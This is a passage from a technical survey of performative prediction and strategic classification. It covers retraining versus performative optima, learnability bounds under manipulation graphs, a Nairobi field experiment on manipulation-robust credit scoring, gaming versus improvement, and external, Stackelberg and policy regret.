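In the university example, γ and β both equal 2 if β counts only changes in exam results, since homework grades do not respond to the forecast. The factor is therefore 0.25, and the distance to the stable model falls from 0.267 to 0.067 to 0.017. In the road example, the loss (y − f)² also gives γ/β = 1. The theorem requires a sensitivity below this ratio, but a response of 60 − f minutes has a sensitivity of exactly 1, so the theorem does not apply.

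Perdomo and colleagues also show that none of the conditions can simply be dropped.

| Condition that fails | Example | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | Loss βyθ with θ between −1 and 1, and y = εθ | θ jumps between 1 and −1, however small ε is, unless it starts at 0 |
| Smoothness | A loss whose slope in θ jumps as y changes | θ alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε) |
| ε below γ/β | Loss (y − θ)² with y = 1 + εθ and ε above 1 | θ grows without limit, unless it starts at the stable model |

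The first example is the most surprising, because a convex loss is usually enough in supervised learning. A linear loss has no curvature, so a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one end of its range to the other.

These are worst cases, and retraining can work even when the guarantee doesn't apply. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 credit records and let applicants adjust three of their ten features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the model and diverged when they responded strongly. A variant that takes one small step per round instead of refitting fully also converged for weak responses, even though none of the tested values of ε, the strength of the response, was below the method's theoretical limit.

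The conditions exclude neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this by letting the distribution depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is reasonable when users see only the predictions, because networks with different weights but identical outputs then affect users in the same way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the resulting theorem no longer requires the loss to be convex in the parameters.

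The learner also has to decide how often to deploy. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, deploying after every new example works well when users respond weakly, but when they respond strongly, it is better to collect more data between deployments. This requires fewer deployments but more data overall.

### Why the optimum has a lower loss

In a group with pass rate p and forecast q, the average squared loss is

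p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the results are, and the second measures how wrong the forecast is. The stable model has a loss of 0.767 × 0.233 = 0.179 from the first term and nothing from the second. For the best model, the terms are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160 and 0.1² = 0.010. Its exaggerated forecasts push the two groups further apart, which makes the results easier to predict and lowers the first term by more than the second rises.

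This is the split between learning and steering from the diagnostic test, now with the stable model in the role of the old one:

Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PO)) = Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PS)) + [Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PO)) − Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PS))]

0.170 = 0.197 + (−0.027).

The optimum does worse than the stable model on the first term, *learning* (0.197 against 0.179), but more than makes up the difference on the term in brackets, *steering*. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post about AI systems that make forecasts, describes the same two incentives. A forecaster whose forecasts affect events gains points both for being accurate and for making the outcome more predictable.

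If forecasts are self-negating, the optimal model understates the difference between the groups instead of exaggerating it. With ε = −0.25, students warned of failure work harder, and the stable model is 0.16 while the optimum is 0.133. At the optimum, the forecast pass rate for the high-grade group is 63%, and the actual rate is 67%. Larger forecast differences would bring the two groups' pass rates closer together and make the results harder to predict.

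The gap between the two targets can be much larger than in these examples. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk of all. A variant of the university example shows how. Let x be +1 for students with an even ID number and −1 for the rest, so that x carries no information and μ = 0. Let the response be strong, with ε = 0.8. Each retraining replaces θ with 0.8θ, so θ converges to 0, where the model gives every student a 50% chance of passing. This forecast is correct, but its loss of 0.25 is the worst that any model can have here. The optimal model predicts that all students with even numbers will pass and all others will fail. Because students respond so strongly, it is right 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.10.

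Perdomo and colleagues give a limit of 2Lε/γ on the distance between the two targets, where L is the largest change in loss when a data point moves by one unit. In the original example the limit is 0.25 and the actual distance is 0.133. With the ID numbers the limit is 0.8, but θ can only range from −0.5 to 0.5, so a learner that starts from the stable model at 0 can't use the limit to rule out any value of θ. Miller and colleagues make the same criticism of the limit in general.

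### What each target requires

A learner can check whether its deployed model is stable by refitting on the data it already has and seeing whether any alternative does better. At θ = 0.267, the refit returns 0.267, so the model is stable. The learner can't check optimality this way, because optimality depends on data that other models would have produced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that stability is a property of a single model, while optimality requires comparing all models, each on the data it would produce.

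Routine monitoring can lead an operator away from the optimum. Suppose the university deploys θ = 0.4. The new records show pass rates of 80% and 20%, so a refit gives θ = 0.3, with a loss of 0.160 on those records. After deployment the loss is 0.175, up from 0.170 before the change. Further rounds give θ = 0.275 and 0.269, with a higher loss each time, until the model is back at 0.267. An operator that wants the optimum would have to switch off automatic retraining. Updates that repeatedly lower the loss on past records but raise it after launch are a sign of this problem, although drift can produce the same pattern, and telling the two apart requires a comparison group.

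There are three main ways to look for the optimum. They differ in how much they assume about the users.

**Derivative-free search** deploys slightly different models, measures the loss of each and moves in the direction that reduces it. It assumes little about how users respond but needs a lot of data. Moving from θ = 0.25 to 0.30 lowers the loss by only 0.006, and the university would need about 10,600 students on each model to reduce the 95% margin of error to that size. Unless the performative risk is convex, the search can also stop at a model that is better than similar models but not the best overall. Miller and colleagues show that the risk is convex for ε up to γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, if the distribution map meets an extra condition. For some simple kinds of response, the risk is convex however strongly users respond.

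**Bandit search** covers the whole range of models. Each deployment reveals a complete dataset, so the learner can calculate how any other model would perform on those data. If the learner also knows an upper limit on ε, it can calculate how much the other model's performance could change once users respond to it, and can reject some models without trying them. In the example, the university can use data from the stable model to rule out only models more than 0.25 away. This excludes θ = 0 but not θ = 0.4, so the university would still have to deploy a model close to 0.4. The exploration needed also grows quickly with the number of parameters.

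**Estimating the distribution map** needs the least data if its assumptions are right. In the first two rounds of retraining, 70% of the high-grade group passed at θ = 0 and 75% at θ = 0.2. If the response is a straight line and nothing else changed between the two terms, then μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, and the university can calculate the optimum of 0.4 without deploying it. A moderate error in the estimate does little harm here. If the university estimated ε = 0.3, it would deploy θ = 0.5, with a loss of 0.175, which is still lower than the stable model's loss.

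Miller and colleagues develop this approach in two stages. The learner first deploys randomly chosen models and fits a line to the responses, then minimises the loss that the fitted line implies. If the data have about as many dimensions as the model has parameters, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to d/Δ, where d is the number of parameters and Δ is the excess loss the learner will accept. Derivative-free search needs on the order of d²/Δ². In their simulation of loan applicants, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while derivative-free search had not fully converged after a million. The test favoured the two-stage method because the simulated applicants respond in exactly the linear way it assumes, which real users may not. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work showing that even a wrong model of the response can beat the assumption-free methods when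 data are scarce, but more data will not remove the error caused by the wrong model.

### Which target to choose

When users respond only weakly to the model, the choice hardly matters. In the university example with ε = 0.05, the two targets are 0.211 and 0.222, and their losses differ by about 0.0001. Retraining is good enough in this case, as it is for any learner with little performative power.

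When users respond strongly to predictions, the optimum has a larger advantage over the stable model, but that advantage depends on the response staying the same. Students may notice that only 80% of those given a 90% forecast pass, and stop believing the forecasts. If they ignored the forecasts altogether, the optimum's loss would rise by 0.080 to 0.250, no better than forecasting 50% for everyone, while the stable model's loss would rise to 0.214. The university would be risking that 0.080 increase for a gain of 0.009 over the stable model. The basic theory leaves out this risk because it assumes a fixed distribution map, although Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention an extension in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust and so change the response.

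A stable model is also the better choice where people rely on the forecast as a statement of fact, or where the operator does not want a system that benefits from steering them. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, discusses a way to train AI forecasters to make stable predictions. The training treats the outcome as if the prediction had no influence on it, which leads to predictions that come true. Retraining has the same effect because each round takes the data as given. Neither method removes the prediction's influence, so the stable forecast still widens the gap between the two groups of students from 40 percentage points to 53.

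### Accurate forecasts can still be undesirable

Retraining requires that the response to a model not jump when the model changes slightly, but many institutions act on thresholds. A school might give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cut-off, so a tiny change in the forecast can have a large effect. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that, however abrupt the response, a learner can efficiently find a forecasting rule whose average error is close to zero, both overall and within many groups defined by people's features and by the forecast itself. The result covers forecasts that affect outcomes but not features, as in the university example.

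The method uses algorithms designed for an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Users who react to a forecast can't cause larger errors than such an opponent could. One such algorithm, called K29, keeps a weighted sum of its past errors, with more weight on cases similar to the current one, and chooses a forecast that makes this sum zero. If no such forecast exists, it chooses 0 or 1, whichever keeps the next error from adding to the sum. The learner runs the algorithm on n people and saves the rule it used for each. For every later person, it picks one of the saved rules at random. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as in ordinary supervised learning. When outcomes are yes or no and the loss is squared error, the resulting forecaster is also stable, meaning that no model in a chosen comparison class does better on the data its forecasts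 produce.

Perdomo then shows that such a forecaster can be useless. Suppose that after a forecast p, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, but its loss is about 0.25, close to the worst possible. A constant forecast of 0 is slightly wrong, since the event happens 1% of the time, but its loss is only 0.01.

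A constant forecast of 1 has the same squared loss, 0.01. If the event is dropping out of school, almost nobody drops out after the first forecast and almost everybody does after the second. So the performative optimum is not necessarily desirable either. At the university, moving from the stable model to the optimum lowers the pass rate of the low-grade group from 23.3% to 20%.

An operator that cares about the outcomes themselves has to include them in the loss. Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that depends on the data, for instance on the average rate of loan default. If the university adds 1 to the loss for every low-grade student who fails, the optimum moves from 0.4 to 0.275. The stable model stays at 0.267, because retraining treats the number of failures as fixed, so the penalty is the same for every model it compares. An operator that relies on retraining therefore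 cannot pursue such a goal by adding this kind of penalty.

### Whether the framework is too broad

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* calls the distribution map "very broad" and lists adversarial attacks and the long-term effects of fairness rules among the problems it covers. Perdomo and colleagues also include reinforcement learning. A definition this broad may not help much with any one case. D(θ) can be any function, so knowing that a system has a distribution map does not tell the operator what its users will do.

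The theorems' convergence guarantee has a related weakness. It requires an upper limit on ε across every possible pair of models, but experiments give only a lower limit, as they do for performative power. An operator can therefore find evidence that the condition fails but can't confirm by experiment that it holds. The operator has to assume a limit, or retrain repeatedly and watch whether the model changes less each time.

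Every operator must also decide whether to deploy a model at all. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues do not consider the case in which nobody deploys a model, so their framework cannot define the effect of deploying one. It can describe what happens when the university tells every student 50%, but not what happens when it tells them nothing. Finding that out requires a comparison group that receives no forecast.

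There is also little applied evidence. In 2021 Miller and colleagues noted that most work in the field was theoretical, and they called for case studies. They also noted that several papers had used the same credit simulator as a benchmark. Such a simulator can show that an algorithm works under a given response, but not that real borrowers respond that way.

The objection is right about the distribution map by itself, but the distinction between the two targets is useful even to an operator who knows nothing about the map. It shows that a model can pass every check on current data and still be the worst one available. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* also makes the framework more practical by sorting problems according to how much the learner knows about the map. A learner that can simulate its users in detail can get close to the optimum before deploying anything. One that knows only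 the general form of the response has to estimate the rest from experiments, and one that knows nothing has to learn from each deployment. Assumptions about what users want and how hard it is for them to change can supply much of the missing knowledge.

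## Learning when users change their features to get a better decision

Before it deploys anything, a lender that decides by credit score knows that applicants want the loan and can change some of the features it sees, such as how many credit cards they hold, but only to a limited extent. In *strategic classification*, people change their features to get a better decision, and these changes either take money or effort or are limited in size.

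A *manipulation graph* shows which changes users can make. Each node is a set of features, and an edge from x to x′ means that a person with features x can present x′. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, assume that users stay where they are if the learner's rule accepts them there or accepts none of their neighbouring nodes. Otherwise they move to a neighbour that the rule accepts. Other researchers specify how much a user loses by making each change, and assume that users make a change only if they gain more from being accepted. The two models are much the same, because the changes worth making also form a graph.

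Let h be the rule, y the user's true label (say, whether they would repay) and x′ the features that the user ends up presenting. The *strategic loss* is

ℓ(h, (x, y)) = 1 if h(x′) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise.

A qualified user therefore causes a loss only if h rejects x and every neighbour of x, while an unqualified user causes a loss if h accepts x or any of its neighbours.

Suppose that people with a score of 600 or more repay, and that anyone can add up to 50 points without becoming more reliable. A cut-off of 600 accepts everyone who started at 550 or more, but a cut-off of 650 accepts exactly the people who started at 600 or more. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) explains that the same correction works for linear rules with many features when users can move a fixed distance in any direction. The strategic loss doesn't count the effort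 of reliable applicants between 600 and 650, who now have to raise their scores to get a loan they already deserved.

### Two measures of how hard a class is to learn

In practice the learner has to find the right cut-off from data. Learning theory measures how hard this is by the class of rules the learner chooses from.

The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs on a score, because a cut-off can accept or reject any single applicant but can't accept the lower of two scores and reject the higher. When examples are random draws from a fixed distribution, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, give the number of examples needed. If some rule in the class is perfect, a learner needs on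 the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples to get an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension. If no rule is perfect, it needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples to get within ε of the best rule's error with the same probability.

The *Littlestone dimension* applies when users arrive one at a time, possibly in the worst order for the learner, and we count the learner's mistakes. It is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on even the best deterministic learner when some rule in the class fits all the answers. For the 101 whole-number cut-offs from 0 to 100, the dimension is 6, because the opponent can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range. If the cut-off can be any real number, the dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1.

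### One centre and a thousand leaves

Ahmadi and colleagues use a star-shaped graph, with one centre and Δ leaves, to show how strategic users affect these guarantees. As an illustration, suppose there are 1,000 professional certificates, so Δ = 1,000. Applicants at the centre have no certificate, and applicants at leaf i hold certificate i. Those at the centre can obtain any one certificate, and those at a leaf can conceal theirs. An employer is choosing among 1,000 hiring rules, where rule i accepts only people who show certificate i. One rule makes no mistakes once applicants have responded to it, but the employer does not know which.

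If applicants could not change their features, the standard *halving* method would solve this quickly. It predicts by majority vote among the rules that have made no mistake so far. Each mistake it makes eliminates at least half of those rules, so with 1,000 rules it makes at most 9 mistakes.

With strategic applicants, halving may never learn the correct rule. Only one of the 1,000 candidate rules accepts each certificate, so the majority vote rejects them all. A qualified applicant without a certificate therefore gains nothing by obtaining one, stays at the centre and is rejected. This mistake eliminates no candidate rules, because under any of them the applicant would have obtained the certificate it accepts and been correctly accepted. The employer therefore repeats the mistake with every applicant of this kind.

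Cleverer deterministic methods also have trouble. Suppose that an opponent sees the employer's current rule and then picks the next applicant.

| Employer's current rule | Next applicant | Employer's mistake | Candidate rules that would also have erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts people without a certificate | Unqualified, holds certificate j | Accepts the applicant, who can conceal the certificate | Only rule j |
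| Rejects everyone | Qualified, has no certificate | Rejects the applicant | None |
| Accepts certificate j but not people without a certificate | Unqualified, holds certificate j | Accepts the applicant | Only rule j |

Every possible rule fits one of these rows, so the employer errs on every applicant. Each mistake rules out at most one candidate rule, so after 999 applicants at least one of the 1,000 candidate rules has made no mistakes, and the opponent can make it the perfect rule. The opponent can therefore force any deterministic learner to make Δ − 1 = 999 mistakes, compared with 9 for halving without strategic behaviour.

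Ahmadi and colleagues also give a method that always learns. It accepts a set of features if at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules do, a much lower bar than a majority. If it wrongly accepts someone, it eliminates every rule that accepts the features presented, which is at least that share. If it wrongly rejects someone, that person cannot have moved, so the method must reject their original features and all the neighbours, at most Δ + 1 nodes. For each node, fewer than 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules accept it, so at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules reject all of them, and the method eliminates those rules. The method makes at most (Δ + 2) ln|H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of candidate rules. This bound is about 6,900 here, although the method never makes more than 999 mistakes on the star itself.

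The trouble arises because the employer must announce a rule before it knows which certificate, if any, the applicant started with. If it could see this first, one mistake would be enough to find the perfect rule. It would accept everyone who starts without a certificate, as all the candidate rules in effect do, and reject everyone else until a rejected applicant with certificate i turned out to be qualified. That mistake would identify rule i as the perfect one.

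### Randomising the rule

Choosing rules at random makes it harder for an opponent to plan against the learner, but how much this helps depends on when users see the chosen rule. In one version that Ahmadi and colleagues study, users know only the probability of each rule when they respond, and the learner can still be forced to make Δ/2 times as many mistakes as the best rule. In the other version, the learner draws a rule and announces it before the user responds, and its average excess over the best rule's mistakes shrinks to zero. The learner achieves this by sometimes announcing that it will accept everyone. Nobody then has a reason to change their features, so the learner sees the original ones and can work out how every candidate rule would have done.

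A lender could copy this by approving a small random share of applicants regardless of what they present, and telling them so in advance. The lender would have to pay for the resulting defaults.

Randomising helps less over long periods. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, prove that when a perfect rule exists and the number of users exceeds the Littlestone dimension times Δ², the worst-case number of mistakes is of the same order for randomised learners as for deterministic ones. The star has a Littlestone dimension of 1, so for Δ = 1,000 this threshold is about a million applicants. With fewer applicants, randomising does reduce worst-case mistakes. Their algorithm's bound for the first 10,000 applicants is about 260 mistakes, up to a constant factor.

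Keeping the rule secret can also let the learner's mistakes grow without limit. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives an example with three nodes and two candidate rules where this happens when users choose based on what has worked best in the past.

### Whether learnable classes stay learnable

The star is a worst case for online learning. With random samples, small changes in people's features can also make a large difference to what a learner can learn, even for simple rules. Filmus and colleagues construct a class of rules on the number line that has VC dimension 1, but whose VC dimension becomes infinite once each person can move a fixed distance.

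A small version of the construction has four rules and two people, who start at 1⅓ and 2⅓ and can each move by up to ⅓.

| Points that the rule accepts | Person at 1⅓ | Person at 2⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1.1 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 2.01 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 1.11 and 2.11 | Accepted | Accepted |

If people don't move, the VC dimension is 1, because no point is accepted by two rules and so no pair of points can receive all four labellings. When people do move, the four rules label these two people in every possible way. The same construction works for any number of people n, using 2ⁿ rules. The decimals of the accepted points encode which people the rule should accept, and users decode this by moving to the nearest accepted point.

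By contrast, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* that essentially every learnable class is also strategically learnable. The two results are compatible because Cohen and colleagues assume that each person has at most k possible changes to choose from, whereas a person who can move anywhere in an interval has infinitely many.

A counting argument shows why a finite k helps. A rule's decisions about n people depend only on how it labels the features they can reach, of which there are at most n(k + 1). A class with VC dimension d can label that many points in at most (e·n(k + 1)/d)ᵈ ways. Producing every possible combination of decisions for the n people would require 2ⁿ labellings, which soon exceeds this limit as n grows. With d = 1 and k = 1,000, 2ⁿ exceeds the limit at n = 16, so the *strategic VC dimension*, which is the VC dimension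 after users have responded, is at most 15. In general it grows in proportion to d log k, apart from a logarithmic factor in d.

The number of mistakes in online learning depends on what the learner observes. In the table, d₁ is the VC dimension, d₂ is the Littlestone dimension, and G is the number of manipulation graphs that the learner considers possible. The entries apply when a perfect rule exists, and they leave out constants, some logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

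| What the learner observes | Samples | Online mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Original features before it chooses a rule | d₁ log k | d₂ log k |
| Features only after users have responded | d₁ log k | d₂ k |
| Original and changed features, but not which of G graphs is correct | d₁ log k + k log G | d₂ k log k + log G |

The settings in the first two rows need the same number of samples because a learner that is only collecting training data can accept everyone and so observe their original features. An online learner cannot separate training from use this way, because each wrong acceptance counts as a mistake.

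The result in the third row requires a short list of possible graphs. Without one, the learner can make far more mistakes. Hutton and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Shao and colleagues for the case where people differ in what they can change and the learner does not know how. The number of mistakes must then grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules. A learner can match this by trying each rule until it fails, so with 1,000 rules no method does much better in the worst case than trial and error.

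Overestimating how users can change their features is safer than guessing. Ahmadi and colleagues show that a variant of their method still works if the learner's graph contains every real edge and some false ones. The bound then uses the larger graph's Δ, so false edges can weaken the guarantee but don't invalidate it.

### What flexible models lose

Neural networks can approximate almost any decision boundary, but Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that they lose this ability when users are strategic. Suppose applicants have two features and can move one unit in any direction. A rule that accepts even a single point lets in everyone within one unit of it, so the smallest group such a rule can accept is a disc with radius 1. If the qualified applicants form a disc with radius ½, no model, however flexible, can accept them and nobody else.

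The same effect smooths outward bulges in the boundary. If the edge of the accepted region has curvature κ (1/r for a circle of radius r) and users can move a distance α, the curvature after they respond is

κ′ = κ/(1 + ακ),

which is always below 1/α. Sharp corners that point outwards become round, and narrow rejected strips between two accepted regions disappear.

This loss of detail can make a class easier to learn. For example, the class of all rules on the number line that accept every whole number and any set of other points has infinite VC dimension. If people can move by one unit, everyone can reach a whole number, so every rule accepts everyone and the VC dimension drops to 0. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that the VC dimension can also grow, and they conjectured that this growth has a limit. The class that Filmus and colleagues later constructed, whose VC dimension grows from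 1 to infinity, shows that there is no such limit for classes in general.

People are unlikely to use such a class. Filmus and colleagues prove that rules remain learnable if both the rules and the possible changes can be described by formulas with a fixed number of parameters, using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This covers linear rules, decision trees, neural networks with common activation functions and most of the usual distance measures. Their most general theorem shows that a finite sample is enough but doesn't bound its size, although they give explicit bounds for many of these cases.

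For the models that operators use in practice, strategic behaviour rarely makes learning from samples impossible. Not knowing what users can change is a more serious obstacle, but an experiment can reduce that uncertainty.

### Measuring the cost of manipulation in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ran such an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow from apps that base credit limits on phone use, and borrowers try to work out which behavior raises their limits. Bloomberg reported that a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in a day. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it inferred about them.

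To find out how hard each behaviour was to change, they first recorded normal phone use and then put random prices on single behaviours. A participant might earn 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call that week. Some prices were negative. The online appendix to a later version (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives the example of a base payment of 100 shillings, minus 3 for every call received in working hours.

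Their model assumes that moving a behaviour from its natural level x to x′ costs a person ½c(x′ − x)². If the rule pays β per unit, the best response is

x′ = x + β/c.

The researchers varied β and observed x′, which let them estimate c. The estimate was about 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for outgoing calls, in cents per squared action. A reward of one cent per text or call would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but only about two extra calls. Manipulation was at least twice as easy for the most able tenth of people as for the least able tenth.

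The learner's predictions get worse mainly because people respond to a reward by different amounts. If everyone responded by sending 29 more texts, the learner could subtract 29 from each person's count and predict as accurately as before. When some people send 60 more and others send no more than usual, the learner can no longer tell from the count who normally sends many texts.

An ordinary linear method chooses the intercept α and the weights β to minimise the average of (y − α − βx)² on past behaviour. The *strategy-robust* estimator minimises

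(y − α − β(x + β/cᵢ))²,

where cᵢ varies between people according to the estimated distribution of costs. The weights now appear twice, because they determine both the prediction and the behaviour that it uses. The estimator therefore tends to put less weight on behaviours that people can easily change. To predict income, the standard rule subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule subtracted only 0.11, but kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

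In the final stage, participants were offered rewards, such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed they were high earners. The researchers randomly assigned the standard or the robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it with a calculator showing what each behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical difference between what people were paid and what they should have received, averaged over all the traits the app tried to infer.

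| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule when disclosing would raise error by only 9.3% over the secret standard rule, from $3.78 to $4.13. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), put the same increase at about 8%. The robust rule did about 11% worse when disclosed than when kept secret.

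This is good evidence that the approach can work outside simulations, because real people responded to real money under random assignment. The size of the benefit is less certain. Among disclosed rules, the robust version's error was 11% lower overall (p = 0.021), but for income alone the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so most of the error did not come from manipulation. The cost model predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rule, which was close to the actual figure, but its prediction of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule was far too high.

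Secrecy may protect a real lender's rule less than it protected the rules in the experiment. Participants faced the secret rules for a week at a time and often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, whereas borrowers can share what they learn for years. Retraining may not solve this problem either. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with easily manipulated features, the standard rule alternated between two sets of weights. In every round they report, its squared error was below 2 on its training data and over 1,000 after deployment. The robust rule's error after deployment was about 7.

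An operator that cannot run a pricing experiment might ask people to guess how users would react to incentives. The researchers had 171 respondents do this for Kenyans. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30), but in simulations a robust rule based on the guesses clearly beat the standard rule for income and did about as well for intelligence.

### Gaming and real improvement

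Making more phone calls does not raise anybody's income, so the Kenyan participants were gaming the rule by changing their features without changing the outcome. Changes that also alter the outcome are *improvements*. For example, studying for an entrance test may make someone a better student, but buying the answers does not.

The learner's best rule depends on which of these it faces. Suppose students need a skill level of 50 to graduate, and applicants can raise their test scores by up to 10 points.

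| Cut-off | Applicant who starts at 45 | If the change is gaming | If the change is improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Reaches 50 and gets in | Fails to graduate, so the rule made a mistake | Graduates |
| 60 | Cannot reach 60 and is rejected | Would have failed, so the rule was right | Stays at 45, so the rule was right |

An applicant who starts at 55 gets in and graduates in all four cases. If the extra points come from gaming, the university should choose 60. If they come from improvement, both cut-offs produce no mistakes, but only the lower one produces an additional graduate. A learner that minimizes only its error rate would not favor the lower cut-off, because the error rate is the same for both.

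Past data may not show which case applies. Suppose half of all students took a preparatory course, and 80% of them passed the exam, compared with 50% of the others. The records would be the same whether the course taught them something or stronger students were more likely to sign up. But if the university starts to reward the course and everyone takes it, the pass rate rises to 80% in the first case and stays at 65% in the second. To tell the cases apart, the university needs to find out what taking the course causes, for example by offering places at random and comparing exam results. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt (2020) use this causal structure to distinguish gaming from improvement.

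Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) model gaming and improvement together in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*. In their model, a person who moves from x to x′ becomes as likely to succeed as people who were already at x′ in the original data. With a single feature, the best cut-off lies between the one that ignores users' responses and the one that treats them all as gaming, or equals one of the two. For linear rules, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. They also find that the rule designed for gaming is a better substitute for the best rule than the one that ignores responses. This supports a strict cut-off when the operator is unsure and cares only about errors, not about how many people improve.

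Their central assumption takes the place of causal knowledge. In the course example, everyone who takes the course is given an 80% chance, which assumes that the course itself teaches them. If stronger students were instead just more likely to sign up, the model would count gaming as improvement.

Guarantees for gaming do not automatically hold for improvement. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proves that a class with a finite strategic VC dimension can still be unlearnable when users can improve. The strategic VC dimension records only who ends up accepted, not which accepted features they move to. That choice does not matter in gaming, where the true label stays the same, but it matters when moving can change the true label. The paper also gives an example where the achievable error is much lower with improvement than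 with gaming, so neither problem is always harder.

In the model of Shrivastava and colleagues, users who respond stop exactly at the cut-off, since going further would take more effort and gain nothing. An unusual number of applicants just above the cut-off is therefore a warning sign of strategic behaviour. Users who respond also change only the feature that earns the most points for the effort. Suppose that an admissions score gives one point for each coursework mark and one for each interview mark, and that an extra mark takes three hours of study in coursework but one hour of coaching for the interview. Every applicant who responds will choose coaching. If only coursework helps students graduate, the university has to cut the interview's weight below a third of a point per mark before studying earns more points for the time, and it then loses some of the information the interview provides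 about applicants who had no coaching.

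## Choosing a measure of regret when users look ahead

An operator that has chosen a cut-off or a price usually wants to know how much better a different one would have worked. When users respond to the rule, the answer depends on what the comparison holds fixed. On the road network described earlier, external regret made the rule of always recommending the side road look much better than it was. In other cases, external regret can rank the best rule last.

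Let aₜ be the rule that the learner deploys in round t, rₜ the user's response and ℓ the loss. Three measures of regret all start from the learner's actual total loss, Σₜ ℓ(aₜ, rₜ(aₜ)), and subtract the total loss of the best fixed rule a. They calculate that second total differently:

- *External regret* keeps the recorded responses and uses Σₜ ℓ(a, rₜ(aₜ)).
- *Stackelberg regret* lets each user respond to the alternative rule and uses Σₜ ℓ(a, rₜ(a)).
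- *Policy regret* is for users who also react to earlier rounds. It replaces the learner's whole sequence of rules with a, a, …, a, lets the same user strategy react to that sequence, and uses Σₜ ℓ(a, rₜ(a, …, a)).

Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced policy regret in 2012. It equals Stackelberg regret if users react only to the current rule. Regret is *linear* if it grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, and *sublinear* if the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

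### A good spam filter that looks bad

*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) proves that low external regret and low Stackelberg regret can be incompatible. The proof uses two linear classifiers and four kinds of user, who can each change their features slightly. The example below presents this construction as a choice between two spam filters, A and B, for every 100 emails.

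| Emails | Under filter A | Under filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 75 legitimate | Senders make a small change and get through | Get through unchanged |
| 5 legitimate | Get through unchanged | Blocked, because no small change would help |
| 15 spam | Get through unchanged | Senders make a small change and get through |
| 5 spam | Senders make a small change and get through | Senders make a small change and get through |

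The operator's records are evidence that filter B is better than filter A, even though B makes more errors. A makes 20 errors, all of them spam that gets through, and B makes 25.

| | Emails written for filter A | Emails written for filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when A scores them | 20 | 90 |
| Errors when B scores them | 5 | 25 |

B seems to make only 5 errors on emails written for A, because it would block spam that the senders had not adapted to B. A seems to make 90 errors on emails written for B, because it would block the 75 legitimate emails whose senders had no reason to change them.

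An operator that uses A for 10,000 emails therefore has a Stackelberg regret of zero and an external regret of 1,500. If it uses B instead, its Stackelberg regret is 500 and its external regret is zero. If it mixes the filters, using A for a share q of the emails, its external regret per 100 emails is 15q and its Stackelberg regret per 100 emails is 5(1 − q), so at least one of them still grows linearly with the number of emails.

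In the terms used for retraining, B is a stable model and A is the performative optimum. An operator that started with A and refitted on its own records would switch to B and stay there.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. The two measures agree when users do not respond, and may still favour the same rule when users respond. Where the measures conflict, an operator that cares about errors after deployment should use Stackelberg regret.

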